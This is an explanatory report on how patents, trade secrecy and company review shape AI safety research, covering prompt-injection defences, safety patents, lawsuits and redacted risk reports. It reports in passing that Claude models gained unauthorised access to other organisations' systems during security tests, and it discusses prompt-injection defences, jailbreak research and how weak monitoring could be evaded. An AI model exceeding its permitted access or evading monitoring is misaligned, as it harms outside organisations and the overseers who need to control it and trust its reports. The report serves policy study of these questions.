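Patents explain very little of this delay. Preamble filed its second application nine days after its report to OpenAI, and was then free to publish what the two applications described. It may have kept quiet for longer to patent improvements, to keep an advantage over competitors, or out of caution, and the filing dates do not show which. The 132 days between the report and Willison's first post are therefore consistent with the company's stated reason but do not prove it.

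The patents could matter more for fixing the flaw. Preamble's second patent describes three ways to protect a model. A filter can search the user's text for commands and delete them. The system can also label each token (a word or piece of a word) as trusted or untrusted, depending on its source, and developers can train the model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The third method is a variant of the second that keeps trusted and untrusted text in separate sequences, much as some computers mark parts of their memory as data so that code stored there will not run.

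In a press release, Preamble (2024) said that its first patent gave it exclusive rights to conduct or license the "mitigation of prompt injection". But a patent covers only the methods in its claims. The main claim of Preamble's second patent requires a system to label instructions as trusted or untrusted, represent them with different sets of tokens, and remove the untrusted ones. A defence that leaves out one of these steps would probably fall outside that claim.

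In his post of 17 September 2022, Willison discussed a similar idea, keeping instructions separate from untrusted input, but he suspected that this was hard to build because vendors would otherwise have done it already. A patent, unlike a trade secret, also binds people who arrive at a method independently. A developer who read only Willison's post and built such a system could therefore still need a licence from Preamble, whose *AI Red Teaming & Adversarial Testing* offers one for the first patent.

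It is unknown whether this has deterred anyone. Willison (2025) wrote in April that there had been "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution to prompt injection before Google DeepMind openly published a new design. Technical difficulty is a more likely cause than Preamble's patents, which cannot have kept a complete fix from the public if none exists. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that language models are inherently easy to confuse in this way and that developers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

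Partial defences can still be valuable, and a secure product may need several of them. Other companies are seeking patents on their defences. The security company CrowdStrike applied for a patent in August 2023, and the patent office was still examining the application in April 2026, according to IPAuthor's *Prevention of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. Enough such patents could create an anticommons, depending on what the big AI developers patent and whether they enforce those patents.

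### How the delays compare

The table gives the main dates for the three cases.

| Case | Private report | Public disclosure of the flaw | Patent | Who gained access to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential power analysis | Before June 1998, to Visa, Mondex and others | 6 June 1998 in the press, 9 June by Kocher | Pending by 9 June 1998; announced April 2004 | Manufacturers under non-disclosure agreements from about 1998; the public in outline from June 1998; paying licensees |
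| Megamos Crypto | November 2012, to the chip maker | August 2015, instead of August 2013 | None involved | The researchers offered EM help in 2012; car owners could read about a partial fix from August 2015 |
| Prompt injection | 3 May 2022, to OpenAI | 12 September 2022 by Willison, 22 September by Preamble | Filed May 2022; granted October 2024 and April 2026 | Anyone could read the patented methods once the application was published, due November 2023, but using them may require a licence |

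Only in the Megamos case can the delay be measured clearly, because the researchers had set a publication date before the lawyers became involved. In the other two cases, nobody outside the companies knows when they would have published with nothing to sell. Cryptography Research may have waited before June 1998 so that it could file its patents, but no public record shows when it made the discovery or how long it waited.

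Once the companies had filed, patents gave them little reason to hide the flaws. Cryptography Research could gain from publicity about its attack, since a manufacturer that did not believe in the danger would not pay for protection. Volkswagen, by contrast, had nothing to sell that would become more valuable if people knew about the weakness, and publication could embarrass it and help thieves. This difference in incentives probably matters more than the difference between patent and trade-secret law. A company that sells security products has a reason to publicise flaws in other companies' products, but it may be as reluctant as Volkswagen to publicise flaws in its own.

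Licensing affected the disclosure of fixes more than the disclosure of flaws. Manufacturers that signed Cryptography Research's secrecy agreements learned the details in 1998, while outsiders had only Kocher's outline. Patents made it easier for the company to offer these agreements, but they also limited the gap between manufacturers and outsiders, because the company eventually had to describe its methods publicly, which a company that relies on trade secrecy never has to do.

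These cases are not a representative sample. All three flaws eventually became public, and injunctions and patent lawsuits leave documents behind. If a company persuades a researcher to drop a paper before anyone else has heard of it, there may be no record to find. A search for well-documented cases will therefore miss the most successful attempts at secrecy, and a trade-secret claim could delay publication for longer than the two years in the Megamos case.

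An AI company could try a version of Volkswagen's argument. Many applications give their model confidential instructions, and a researcher can sometimes demonstrate prompt injection by making the model reveal them. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a law firm's briefing from July 2026, says no court has definitively decided whether this is unlawful taking of a trade secret or permissible reverse engineering. The firm thinks existing decisions favour the companies. A researcher can reduce the risk by making the model produce a harmless sentence instead, which demonstrates the same flaw without revealing anything the company could call a secret.

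## What do AI developers and universities patent, and does it include safety methods?

Some AI developers patent heavily and others hardly at all. In July 2026, Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* published patent data company IFI Claims' counts of AI patent applications.

| Company | US applications for AI patents, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 |
| Google | 671 |
| Microsoft | 585 |
| OpenAI | 27 |
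| Anthropic | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |
| xAI | 0 |

Google applied for about 25 times as many patents as OpenAI, but the difference in patents doesn't imply an equal difference in research. Large technology companies have patented routinely for decades, partly to deter lawsuits. IFI's Lily Iacurci told Axios that some AI companies hold only a few defensive patents or rely more on trade secrets.

Patent applications normally stay confidential for 18 months, so in July 2026 no outsider could have counted everything that companies filed in 2025. IFI must have counted either the 2025 filings that were already public or the applications that the patent office published in 2025, many of which would have been filed in 2023 and 2024. The figures also don't separate safety methods from other inventions, which would require reading the patents.

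### What OpenAI's patents cover

*What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), by the patent firm PatentVest, sorts OpenAI's 69 patent families. A patent family is a group of filings that protect the same invention in different countries or forms. OpenAI filed 49 of the families itself, none before mid-2022. It acquired 16 with the chip start-up Rain and four with the database company Rockset.

Most of OpenAI's 49 patents protect features that customers can see, such as ChatGPT's memory, the Canvas editing pane and the Sora video generator. PatentVest found no patents on model architecture, on initial training methods, or on alignment methods, which train a model to behave as its developer intends. It suggests that OpenAI patents what competitors could observe and copy, and keeps its internal processes secret. OpenAI had also published some of its most important methods, including the use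 of human feedback to train models, and nobody can now patent what those papers describe.

Yet PatentVest also lists a group of six under the label "training, scaling and safety". Taken one by one, only three of them have much to do with safety:

| Patent document | What it describes | Safety purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US12079587B1, granted | Whisper, a model that transcribes and translates speech | None |
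| US12073299B2, granted | Turning text and code into numbers so that a search can match meanings | None |
| US12387007B2, granted | Removing personal information from text | Privacy |
| US12406207B2, granted | A platform for building custom assistants, with an automated policy check before release | One component |
| US2024362421A1, application | Detecting sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content | Content moderation |
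| US2025348482A1, application | Training a fast search assistant on examples from a slower one | None |

In the privacy patent, a large "teacher" model is trained to identify private names from context. It would mark a patient's name in medical notes for removal, but not a politician's name in a newspaper article. A smaller "student" model, which is cheaper to run, is trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs and does the redacting. For content moderation, OpenAI describes a process in which developers train a classifier, clean its training data and retrain it until the results stabilize. The method is also meant to detect classifiers that rely on a single loaded word and ignore the rest of the sentence.

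All three inventions check text or products around a model rather than changing how the model tends to behave. PatentVest can therefore fairly say that OpenAI has no alignment patents, though it has a few on safety.

Other safety steps are included in patent filings for products. One OpenAI patent application covers an agent that operates a computer by sending clicks to whatever program is open. Before each action, a safety layer checks the agent's written description of the action and blocks it if it looks dangerous. The filing's title mentions only an "overlay application", so searching titles for "safety" would miss it.

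A patent search for "alignment" can also make safety methods look patented when they are not. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents*, a 2024 post on an intellectual property blog, reproduces a claim from one of OpenAI's granted text-editing patents that includes the step of "aligning the language model". But a method infringes a claim only if it includes every step. This claim also requires the system to start from an empty prompt, generate a text, take new instructions and replace part of what it wrote, so a laboratory that only aligns a model would not infringe it.

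PatentVest's findings are limited in the same way, because the firm worked mostly from the patents' long descriptions and not from their claims, which are usually narrower. It also warns that any applications OpenAI has filed since about early 2025 are not yet public. PatentVest sells patent services and wrote its analysis for investors ahead of OpenAI's planned stock market listing, so it gains from presenting patents as important. This makes its remarks on the portfolio's value less reliable, but it matters little for its list of what the patents describe, which anyone can check against the public record.

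Anthropic has even fewer patents of its own. PatentVest attributes about 17 patent families to Anthropic but estimates that the company originally filed only one, which covers an agent that operates software. Anthropic bought nearly all the others, the oldest of which came from IBM. The seven applications that IFI counted for 2025 may therefore include later filings in families that Anthropic had bought.

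The order of events suggests that OpenAI's content moderation patent did not delay a paper. OpenAI researchers publicly described a moderation system of this kind in August 2022, including a way to find rare examples for retraining. The patent office published the application in 2024, so under the 18-month rule OpenAI probably first filed it between mid-2022 and mid-2023. If the paper came first, a filing in that period would still fall within the US grace period, but the paper would have prevented OpenAI from getting a European patent.

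### Who else patents safety methods?

Patents on defences are more common among companies that sell defences. HiddenLayer, a start-up that protects other companies' AI systems, is one of the most active in patenting. It divides its granted patents into four groups: 14 on protecting language models, five on checking that nobody has tampered with a model, two on detecting attacks as they happen, and four on encryption.

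Patent Leaderboard lists a dozen granted patents by Tanner Burns, one of HiddenLayer's inventors. Judging by their titles, they include a classifier that detects prompt injection (granted in March 2025), a blocklist for a model's outputs (November 2025), a scanner for threats hidden in model files (May 2025) and a way to stop a model from leaking information (December 2024). These are standard kinds of defence. A blocklist, for instance, stops a reply that matches something the model should never reveal. The claims of HiddenLayer's blocklist patent must set out a particular way of building or using a blocklist, one that was new when the company filed, so the patent doesn't give it control over all blocklists.

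HiddenLayer describes its patents as "proof of solving problems no one else has", which overstates what a patent shows. The patent office checks whether an invention is new and not obvious, but it doesn't measure how many attacks a filter stops or how many harmless requests it blocks.

Larger companies are seeking similar patents. The Daily Upside's *Google Patent Keeps Your Data Under Wraps* describes a Google application for automatically removing personal details from a query before it reaches a model. The Daily Upside's *IBM Protects AI From Being Swayed by Bad Data* covers an IBM application for protecting a model against poisoned training data, which attackers have altered in ways that people and software struggle to notice. The patent office may narrow or refuse either application. Google and Microsoft file so many AI applications each year that they may well own more safety patents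 than the start-ups do.

Several companies can hold or seek patents on methods that serve the same purpose, such as protecting personal data. OpenAI has a granted patent on redaction, HiddenLayer has one on detecting and protecting personal information in generative AI, and Google has applied for one on much the same subject. A developer that wants to keep private details away from its model might have to study all three, though it might find that its own method differs from each of them and needs no licence.

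In April 2026 OpenAI released a free alternative for this purpose, Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal information in text. *Privacy filter* (2026), a post by an early user, reports that it recognises eight categories, including names, addresses and passwords used by programs, and that OpenAI released it under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence lets users practise any of the releaser's patents that the released work necessarily infringes, so anyone can use the filter without paying even if OpenAI's redaction patent covers it. The permission doesn't extend to a filter that someone else writes from scratch, or to patents held by HiddenLayer or Google.

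University researchers have founded some of the companies in this market. Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities* profiles Yaron Singer, then a Harvard computer science professor, who co-founded Robust Intelligence in 2019. The company tests AI models for weaknesses, and Cisco bought it in August 2024. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2025* lists a patent that Cisco received in June 2025, titled "Prompt injection detection for large language models".

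This invention may not have come from Robust Intelligence, since Cisco has its own security researchers. Even if it did, it probably did not delay any of Singer's earlier university work, because prompt injection became widely known only in 2022. Robust Intelligence was also willing to publish attacks. In December 2023, Singer and others at the company released a paper with researchers at Yale on an automated way to make chatbots ignore their safety rules. As with smart cards, a company that sells protection had good reason to publicise the danger. It is harder to establish whether Robust Intelligence filed for patents on its defences before describing them, and one company is in any case weak evidence about academic founders in general.

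### OpenAI's patent pledge

A patent doesn't deter anyone if its owner reliably promises not to enforce it. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledges to use its patents "only defensively", which is in substance a promise not to sue first. The promise no longer applies to anyone who threatens or brings a claim against OpenAI, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

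Lawyers at the patent firm MBHB had already criticised the same wording in October 2024. *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* argues that the exception for harm could cover almost anyone, including a competitor that takes OpenAI's customers, a critic who damages its reputation, or a company whose model gives wrong answers to users it shares with OpenAI. MBHB also objects that a statement on a website is not a contract, so OpenAI could withdraw it at any time, and a company that bought the patents would probably not have to honour it.

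MBHB is probably right about the pledge's wording but too dismissive of its legal effect. If a patent owner misleads someone into believing it won't sue, and that person relies on this belief and would be harmed by enforcement, US courts can refuse to enforce the patent against them. A developer that built a product around OpenAI's pledge could try this defence, but it would have to show that its reliance was reasonable, which the pledge's broad exceptions make difficult.

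The exception for harm is awkward for safety research because a paper that exposes a flaw in ChatGPT could plausibly harm OpenAI. The risk to the researchers is still small, because OpenAI would have a claim only if they had used one of its patented methods. A rival developer that installed OpenAI's redaction method would face more risk, because it would be using the method commercially and competing with OpenAI.

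The IPKat blog noted that OpenAI had paid for unusually fast examination and obtained some patents within nine or ten months of filing, in some cases by giving up part of the patent term. Because an owner can sue only after the patent is granted, the blog inferred that OpenAI wanted at least the option to sue. However, the patent suits that drew attention in 2026 were against AI developers.

### Will universities enforce their AI patents?

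On 20 July 2026 the University of Tennessee Research Foundation, a separate non-profit that licenses the university's inventions, sued Anthropic for patent infringement in federal court in Delaware. Brittain reported for Reuters that this was thought to be the first patent suit against Anthropic, and that the foundation wants damages and an order to stop the alleged infringement.

The two patents come from professors who design computing systems inspired by the brain. The Next Web's *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network patents* traces them to TENNLab, a university group that has worked in this area since 2014 and builds both software networks and custom chips. The complaint singles out Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The university reportedly argues that Anthropic's products use the patented methods for constructing brain-like networks when they schedule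 background work and consolidate memory.

That may be difficult to prove. Claude is a language model, and a judge must decide what the patents' claims mean before anyone can compare them with Anthropic's software. Anthropic had not formally responded when The Next Web wrote about the case in July, and the docket summary in GreyB's *University of Tennessee Research Foundation v. Anthropic PBC* still showed no outcome in August. Patent cases in Delaware commonly take two years or more to reach trial, so a verdict before 2028 is unlikely, though the parties could settle sooner.

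The suit already shows that an organisation acting for a university will go to court over AI patents it had left unused, so a developer cannot safely assume that an old university patent is harmless because its owner has not enforced it for years. Ritti (2026) writes in *US lawsuit against Anthropic highlights hidden value in aging AI patents* that the two patents are widely cited but nobody had asserted them before, and that the case could prompt other technology transfer offices to review their own patents.

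Robert (2026), in *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?*, reports that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) filed three patent suits against cloud companies between May and early December, two against Microsoft and one against Amazon. The latest concerns Microsoft's Adams Bridge Accelerator, an open-source chip design used in its data centres. The design speeds up forms of encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers, so MIT is asserting a patent against a security measure that Microsoft has shared publicly. Publishing the design did not protect Microsoft from someone else's patent, and other companies that adopt it may now worry about similar claims.

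Neither university's patents cover a way to make AI models safer. Both universities sued large companies, which fits the earlier evidence that patent owners have little to gain from suing academics.

Companies are suing AI developers over patents too. Quinn (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*, reports that Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI over five patents. In November a Texas company sued Anthropic over patents on "attention", a technique for weighing which parts of an input matter most, according to Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*. A patent litigator quoted by Robert expects a wave of such cases, like the one that followed the internet boom. Patent litigators would benefit from a wave, but the number of suits in the second half of 2026 gives the prediction some support.

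### Ex parte Desjardins and training methods

Until recently, applicants trying to patent a new way of training a model risked having it rejected as abstract mathematics. A 2025 decision by the US patent office, *Ex parte Desjardins*, made such rejections harder to justify.

The application, from Google DeepMind, addressed a common problem in which a model trained on a new task tends to get worse at earlier ones. The claimed method estimates how much each weight matters to the earlier task, then trains the model on the new task with a penalty for changing the important weights. The model can adjust the less important ones freely, so it learns the new task and keeps most of its old ability.

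An appeal panel at the patent office had rejected the claims as an abstract idea. In September 2025 a review panel that included the office's new director, John Squires, overturned that rejection. It reasoned that the method improved how the model itself worked, since the model kept its earlier skills and the system needed less storage. The office made the decision a binding precedent for its appeal judges in November and told examiners in December to consider it.

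Google DeepMind did not get its patent from this decision, because the panel left in place a separate finding that the claims were obvious. The decision also does not bind the courts. In April 2025, in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, the federal appeals court that hears patent cases ruled that applying established machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough for a patent. An applicant can now more easily get a training method past an examiner, but a judge may still invalidate the patent later.

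*Desjardins* matters for alignment because many alignment methods are training methods. A laboratory that found a way to make a model resist prompt injection could describe it as an improvement in how the model works, as Google DeepMind did with its own method. Further training can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, so a developer might want to protect the weights responsible for that behaviour, perhaps with a method similar to the one in *Desjardins*. An evaluation score would still not qualify as an improvement in how the model works, because it is only a fact about the model. The decision therefore widens the gap between what researchers can earn from safety methods and what they can earn from findings that a system is unsafe.

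Patenting could also make some methods public, because a developer that would otherwise have kept its training technique secret must describe it to get a patent. However, patents tend to reveal less than a good research paper. IPKat notes that OpenAI's patent descriptions cover architecture and training only in broad terms and need not include a model's code.

### Is there a thicket of safety patents?

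A thicket is an anticommons made up of overlapping patents. Filters for language models come closest to forming one. Preamble, HiddenLayer and Cisco all hold patents on defences against prompt injection, and CrowdStrike had an application pending in April 2026. The number of owners matters more than the number of patents, because one owner can license many patents in a single agreement, as HiddenLayer could with all 14 of its language-model patents.

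The four patent owners could still make it harder for others to use these defences, but there is little sign so far that they block anyone. Each patent covers a particular way of detecting or neutralising an attack, and developers have many ways to choose from. None of the 2026 lawsuits described here concerns a safety method. Patents seem even less likely to obstruct alignment training, since PatentVest found no OpenAI patent on it and much of the basic work is already public.

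That could change without the public noticing for some time. If *Desjardins* persuaded developers to start patenting alignment methods in October 2025, the first applications would not normally be published until about April 2027. Google and Microsoft have patent departments that could file many of them.

Changes of ownership are another risk. OpenAI acquired 20 of its patent families by buying two start-ups, and security start-ups that fail or merge will also pass on their patents. The threat of a countersuit cannot deter a buyer that has no products, and such a buyer may own patents only to collect fees.

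A patent thicket would arise most directly from a rule or industry standard that required one specific defence. Developers can avoid most software patents by using a different method, but not if a regulator or a large customer requires the patented one. Telecommunications standards bodies commonly deal with this by asking participants to declare relevant patents and promise licences on reasonable terms before a standard is final. A body that wrote technical standards for AI safety could do the same.

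## Do AI companies hold back their own safety and security research for commercial reasons?

AI companies have withheld safety-related work, and in several cases their staff reported a commercial reason or the company stated one. A company can keep its researchers' findings private without a patent or court order by refusing to approve the paper. Outsiders cannot count unpublished papers, so most of the evidence is individual cases. The sources range from one unnamed person in a newspaper to a signed letter from the company.

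### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Their sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) says the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers, to stop competitors from benefiting.

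An embargo of that kind mainly protects techniques that improve products. The claim that DeepMind also held back unflattering results is more worrying for safety. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that these results included weaker performance by Google's own models and weaknesses in OpenAI's. One person told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look like a hostile tit-for-tat.

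DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. In that reply, it did not dispute the stricter review that several scientists had described. It is less certain that DeepMind blocked the ChatGPT paper, because a person close to the company told the newspaper that it does not block papers on security flaws and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the problem. DeepMind researchers and several academics had already published one such paper in November 2023, which showed that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reproduce passages from its training data.

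If the tit-for-tat account is right, AI developers have a reason to keep quiet about flaws in each other's models, because a developer that exposes a competitor's model can expect the competitor to examine its models in return. Security firms mostly lack this reason. The smart card company in the earlier case, for example, could publicise other companies' flaws without fearing retaliation in kind. Two AI developers could end up keeping quiet about each other without any agreement, although their researchers are among the people best able to find such flaws.

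Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who co-wrote the 2023 ChatGPT paper, described the problem under his own name a month before the newspaper did. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) announced that he was leaving DeepMind after seven years because its leadership no longer supported his kind of security and privacy research. He wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through, regardless of the rules.

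This is first-hand testimony from a named researcher, and it supports the claim that approval became harder. It does not establish that the reason was commercial, because he chose not to give details of his complaints. He did write that scientific papers should be free of public-relations puff and of "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief", which suggests that reviewers wanted to change the wording of papers as well as delay them. Such edits are hard to detect from outside, like the deletions that some company sponsors can demand from academics.

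DeepMind continued to publish some security work. Later in March 2025 it released a paper, co-written by Carlini, on the defence against prompt injection that Willison welcomed as a rare advance. A defence reflects well on the company that publishes it, so DeepMind could have published this paper even under a policy that made it harder to publish about weaknesses.

Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, from January 2026, describes the same trend across the industry, with companies keeping research private that they might once have shared. By August 2026, DeepMind was also losing more of its researchers. Nolan cites an estimate by the data company Zeki that DeepMind hired about 12 research and advanced-engineering staff for each one who left in spring 2023, but only about two in summer 2026. A quarter of those who left in the latest 12 months went to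 Anthropic.

Zeki's founder linked the losses partly to the publication rules. Staff also mentioned higher pay elsewhere, low morale and the chance to own valuable shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies also keep much of their work on model training private, so a wish to publish freely cannot explain most of the moves. That wish may matter more to safety researchers, but the figures do not include a separate count for them. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up day-to-day control in August 2026, so any change to the rules may now depend largely on his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu.

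### What Anthropic publishes and what it redacts

Carlini moved to Anthropic because its staff seemed to share his view of publication. He said the company kept its work on better models and products private but published safety research because "safety is something that shouldn't be a competitive advantage". He based this on more than twenty hours of conversations before he started, and acknowledged that he had received assurances others might not get. His account of Anthropic was therefore a well-informed prediction, whereas he described DeepMind from experience.

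Anthropic has since published findings that reflect badly on itself. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages redacted, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". As The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out, the report also admits that for eleven months, filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations.

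Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic had announced three of the incidents in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in transcripts missing from that search, which were discovered while staff were assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

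Anthropic notified the organisations whose systems the models had entered, so news of those incidents might have emerged anyway. The filter failure is better evidence of openness, because outsiders would have struggled to discover it.

METR's staff read a fuller internal version of Anthropic's risk report, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But the examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

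Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing, and its comments led only to small changes that did not affect their conclusions. The public therefore learned that the missing examples weakened Anthropic's case, but not what the examples were. The review is strong evidence that redactions can distort what outsiders believe, because the reviewers had read the withheld text. It is not evidence of a commercial motive, since detailed examples of what monitoring misses could help a person or a model evade that monitoring.

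METR had less difficulty in earlier reviews. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had access to five passages missing from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

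In November 2026, Anthropic openly gave a commercial reason for redacting evidence from a safety-related report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because developers may have less time to find and correct problems if AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the material was confidential and could help competing developers move faster.

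METR acknowledged that the missing evidence was open to interpretation, so other researchers might have drawn different conclusions from it. This mattered because in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

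The redactions led to a dispute with the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, calling the omitted information "highly commercially sensitive" and repeating that it could speed up other developers' work. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that this reasoning added to concerns that companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety". He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

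Anthropic's reason is commercial, but it may also concern safety. White noted that the company's chief executive had called on AI companies to "pace the frontier". If rapid progress is dangerous, helping competitors go faster adds to the danger. That argument justifies keeping the details from other developers. It is a much weaker reason for refusing to show them in confidence to a parliamentary committee, which does not build AI models, although the details could still leak.

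### What safety-reporting laws let companies redact

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

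The company first decides what counts as a trade secret, and no official has to approve that decision before publication. Under US law, even the knowledge that a method does not work can be a trade secret, since a competitor who knew it would save the cost of trying the method. A developer could plausibly argue that a failed safety technique qualifies. The argument is weaker for a result that merely embarrasses the company, because bad publicity is not obviously the kind of economic loss that trade-secret law is meant to prevent.

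Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI report more about their most capable models to the EU's AI Office than to the public. They may remove sensitive commercial information from any summary they publish.

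METR's terms for its November assessments were stricter than California's law in one respect. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted text. Under California's law, the company itself explains the redaction, so readers know that something is missing but get no independent opinion on whether it would change the conclusion.

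### Two OpenAI decisions from 2024

These laws do not require a company to release a safety tool it has built. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's watermark for ChatGPT's text had been ready to release for about a year. A language model chooses each word, or part of a word, from several likely candidates. The watermark uses a secret key to influence these choices slightly, which leaves a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector with the key can find. With enough text, the detector was reportedly 99.9% accurate.

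According to the newspaper, OpenAI had surveyed loyal ChatGPT users, and nearly a third said they would use it less if it watermarked its text and a competitor's product did not. OpenAI confirmed that the watermarking method existed but gave other reasons for caution. People could remove the watermark by having another model reword the text, and detection might stigmatise non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to help them write.

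The survey shows that OpenAI knew of a commercial cost, but not that this cost decided whether it released the tool. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who developed the method while working at OpenAI, had described the idea in a public lecture in 2022, but teachers and publishers did not have the working tool.

Google, by contrast, published its own text watermark, SynthID-Text, in October 2024 and released the code. It had tested the watermark on about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, and users did not rate them noticeably worse. This is reassuring about the quality of watermarked text, but OpenAI's users may have worried instead that a teacher or employer could catch them using AI. A year after the newspaper's report, OpenAI still had not released its watermark. The decision is no longer entirely its own, because an EU AI Act requirement to mark AI-generated text in a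 machine-detectable form is due to apply from 2026.

The other decision concerned the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. When OpenAI introduced its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of this reasoning. The company said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". Competitive advantage was at stake because a competitor could use the full reasoning to train its own model. Monitoring was a safety consideration, since OpenAI wanted to check the reasoning for signs of deception or other misbehaviour and so did not want to train the model to make that text presentable. Without such training, the text might be unfit to show to customers.

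This is stronger evidence than the watermark report, because the company named competitive advantage as a factor. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much that influenced the decision, and the safety reason could have led to the same one. The decision left independent researchers unable to check whether a summary omitted something important.

OpenAI loosened the policy after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that displayed its reasoning in full, in January 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credited R1 with changing the company's view, and in February OpenAI began showing more detailed summaries of its models' reasoning. In August 2025 it released two models, called gpt-oss, that anyone could download and whose full reasoning users could read. Its commercial models continued to show summaries that year. Competition probably explains much of the shift towards openness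 in this case, because the safety reasons for the policy had not changed between September 2024 and February 2025.

### Which topics do companies publish on?

Counts of published papers can show whether companies neglect certain topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with those from six US universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers used a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from their titles and abstracts and sort them into eight categories. They divided credit for each paper among institutions according to each one's share of the authors.

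By this measure, companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, 16% compared with 12%. Their work focused on aligning and testing models, mostly before release. The study found far less research on what happens once people use the products. In a separate keyword search, only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, misinformation or persuasion, compared with 6% of university papers.

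Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives help explain this gap. Companies hold the records of how their products behave in use, but those records may reveal bias or manipulation that could lead to lawsuits. If fear of embarrassment were the main cause, companies would publish least on the topics most damaging to their own products. The study's figures, converted here to rates per 1,000 generative AI papers, only partly fit that prediction.

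| Topic | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Factual and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies published about twice as often as universities on errors, which damage a product's reputation but customers also want fixed. The two groups published equally often on persuasion and flattery. Much of the gap is in medicine, where universities have the advantage of medical schools and hospitals. The gap in misinformation research fits the commercial explanation better, although universities also have social scientists who study misinformation for other reasons. Several rates are based on fewer than ten company papers, so a few more could change the results.

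The study also left out system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models. These often include unfavourable test results, so the study's counts understate what companies disclose. Besides commerce, Strauss and colleagues name a second cause, the belief among many company researchers that the greatest danger comes from future, more autonomous models. A researcher who believes this would choose to work on alignment even if nobody objected to a paper on misinformation.

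The study found that publication in general declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. That is consistent with Carlini's account of several years of growing difficulty publishing. But Google merged its two main AI laboratories in 2023 and moved many researchers onto Gemini, so those researchers may have had fewer papers to submit.

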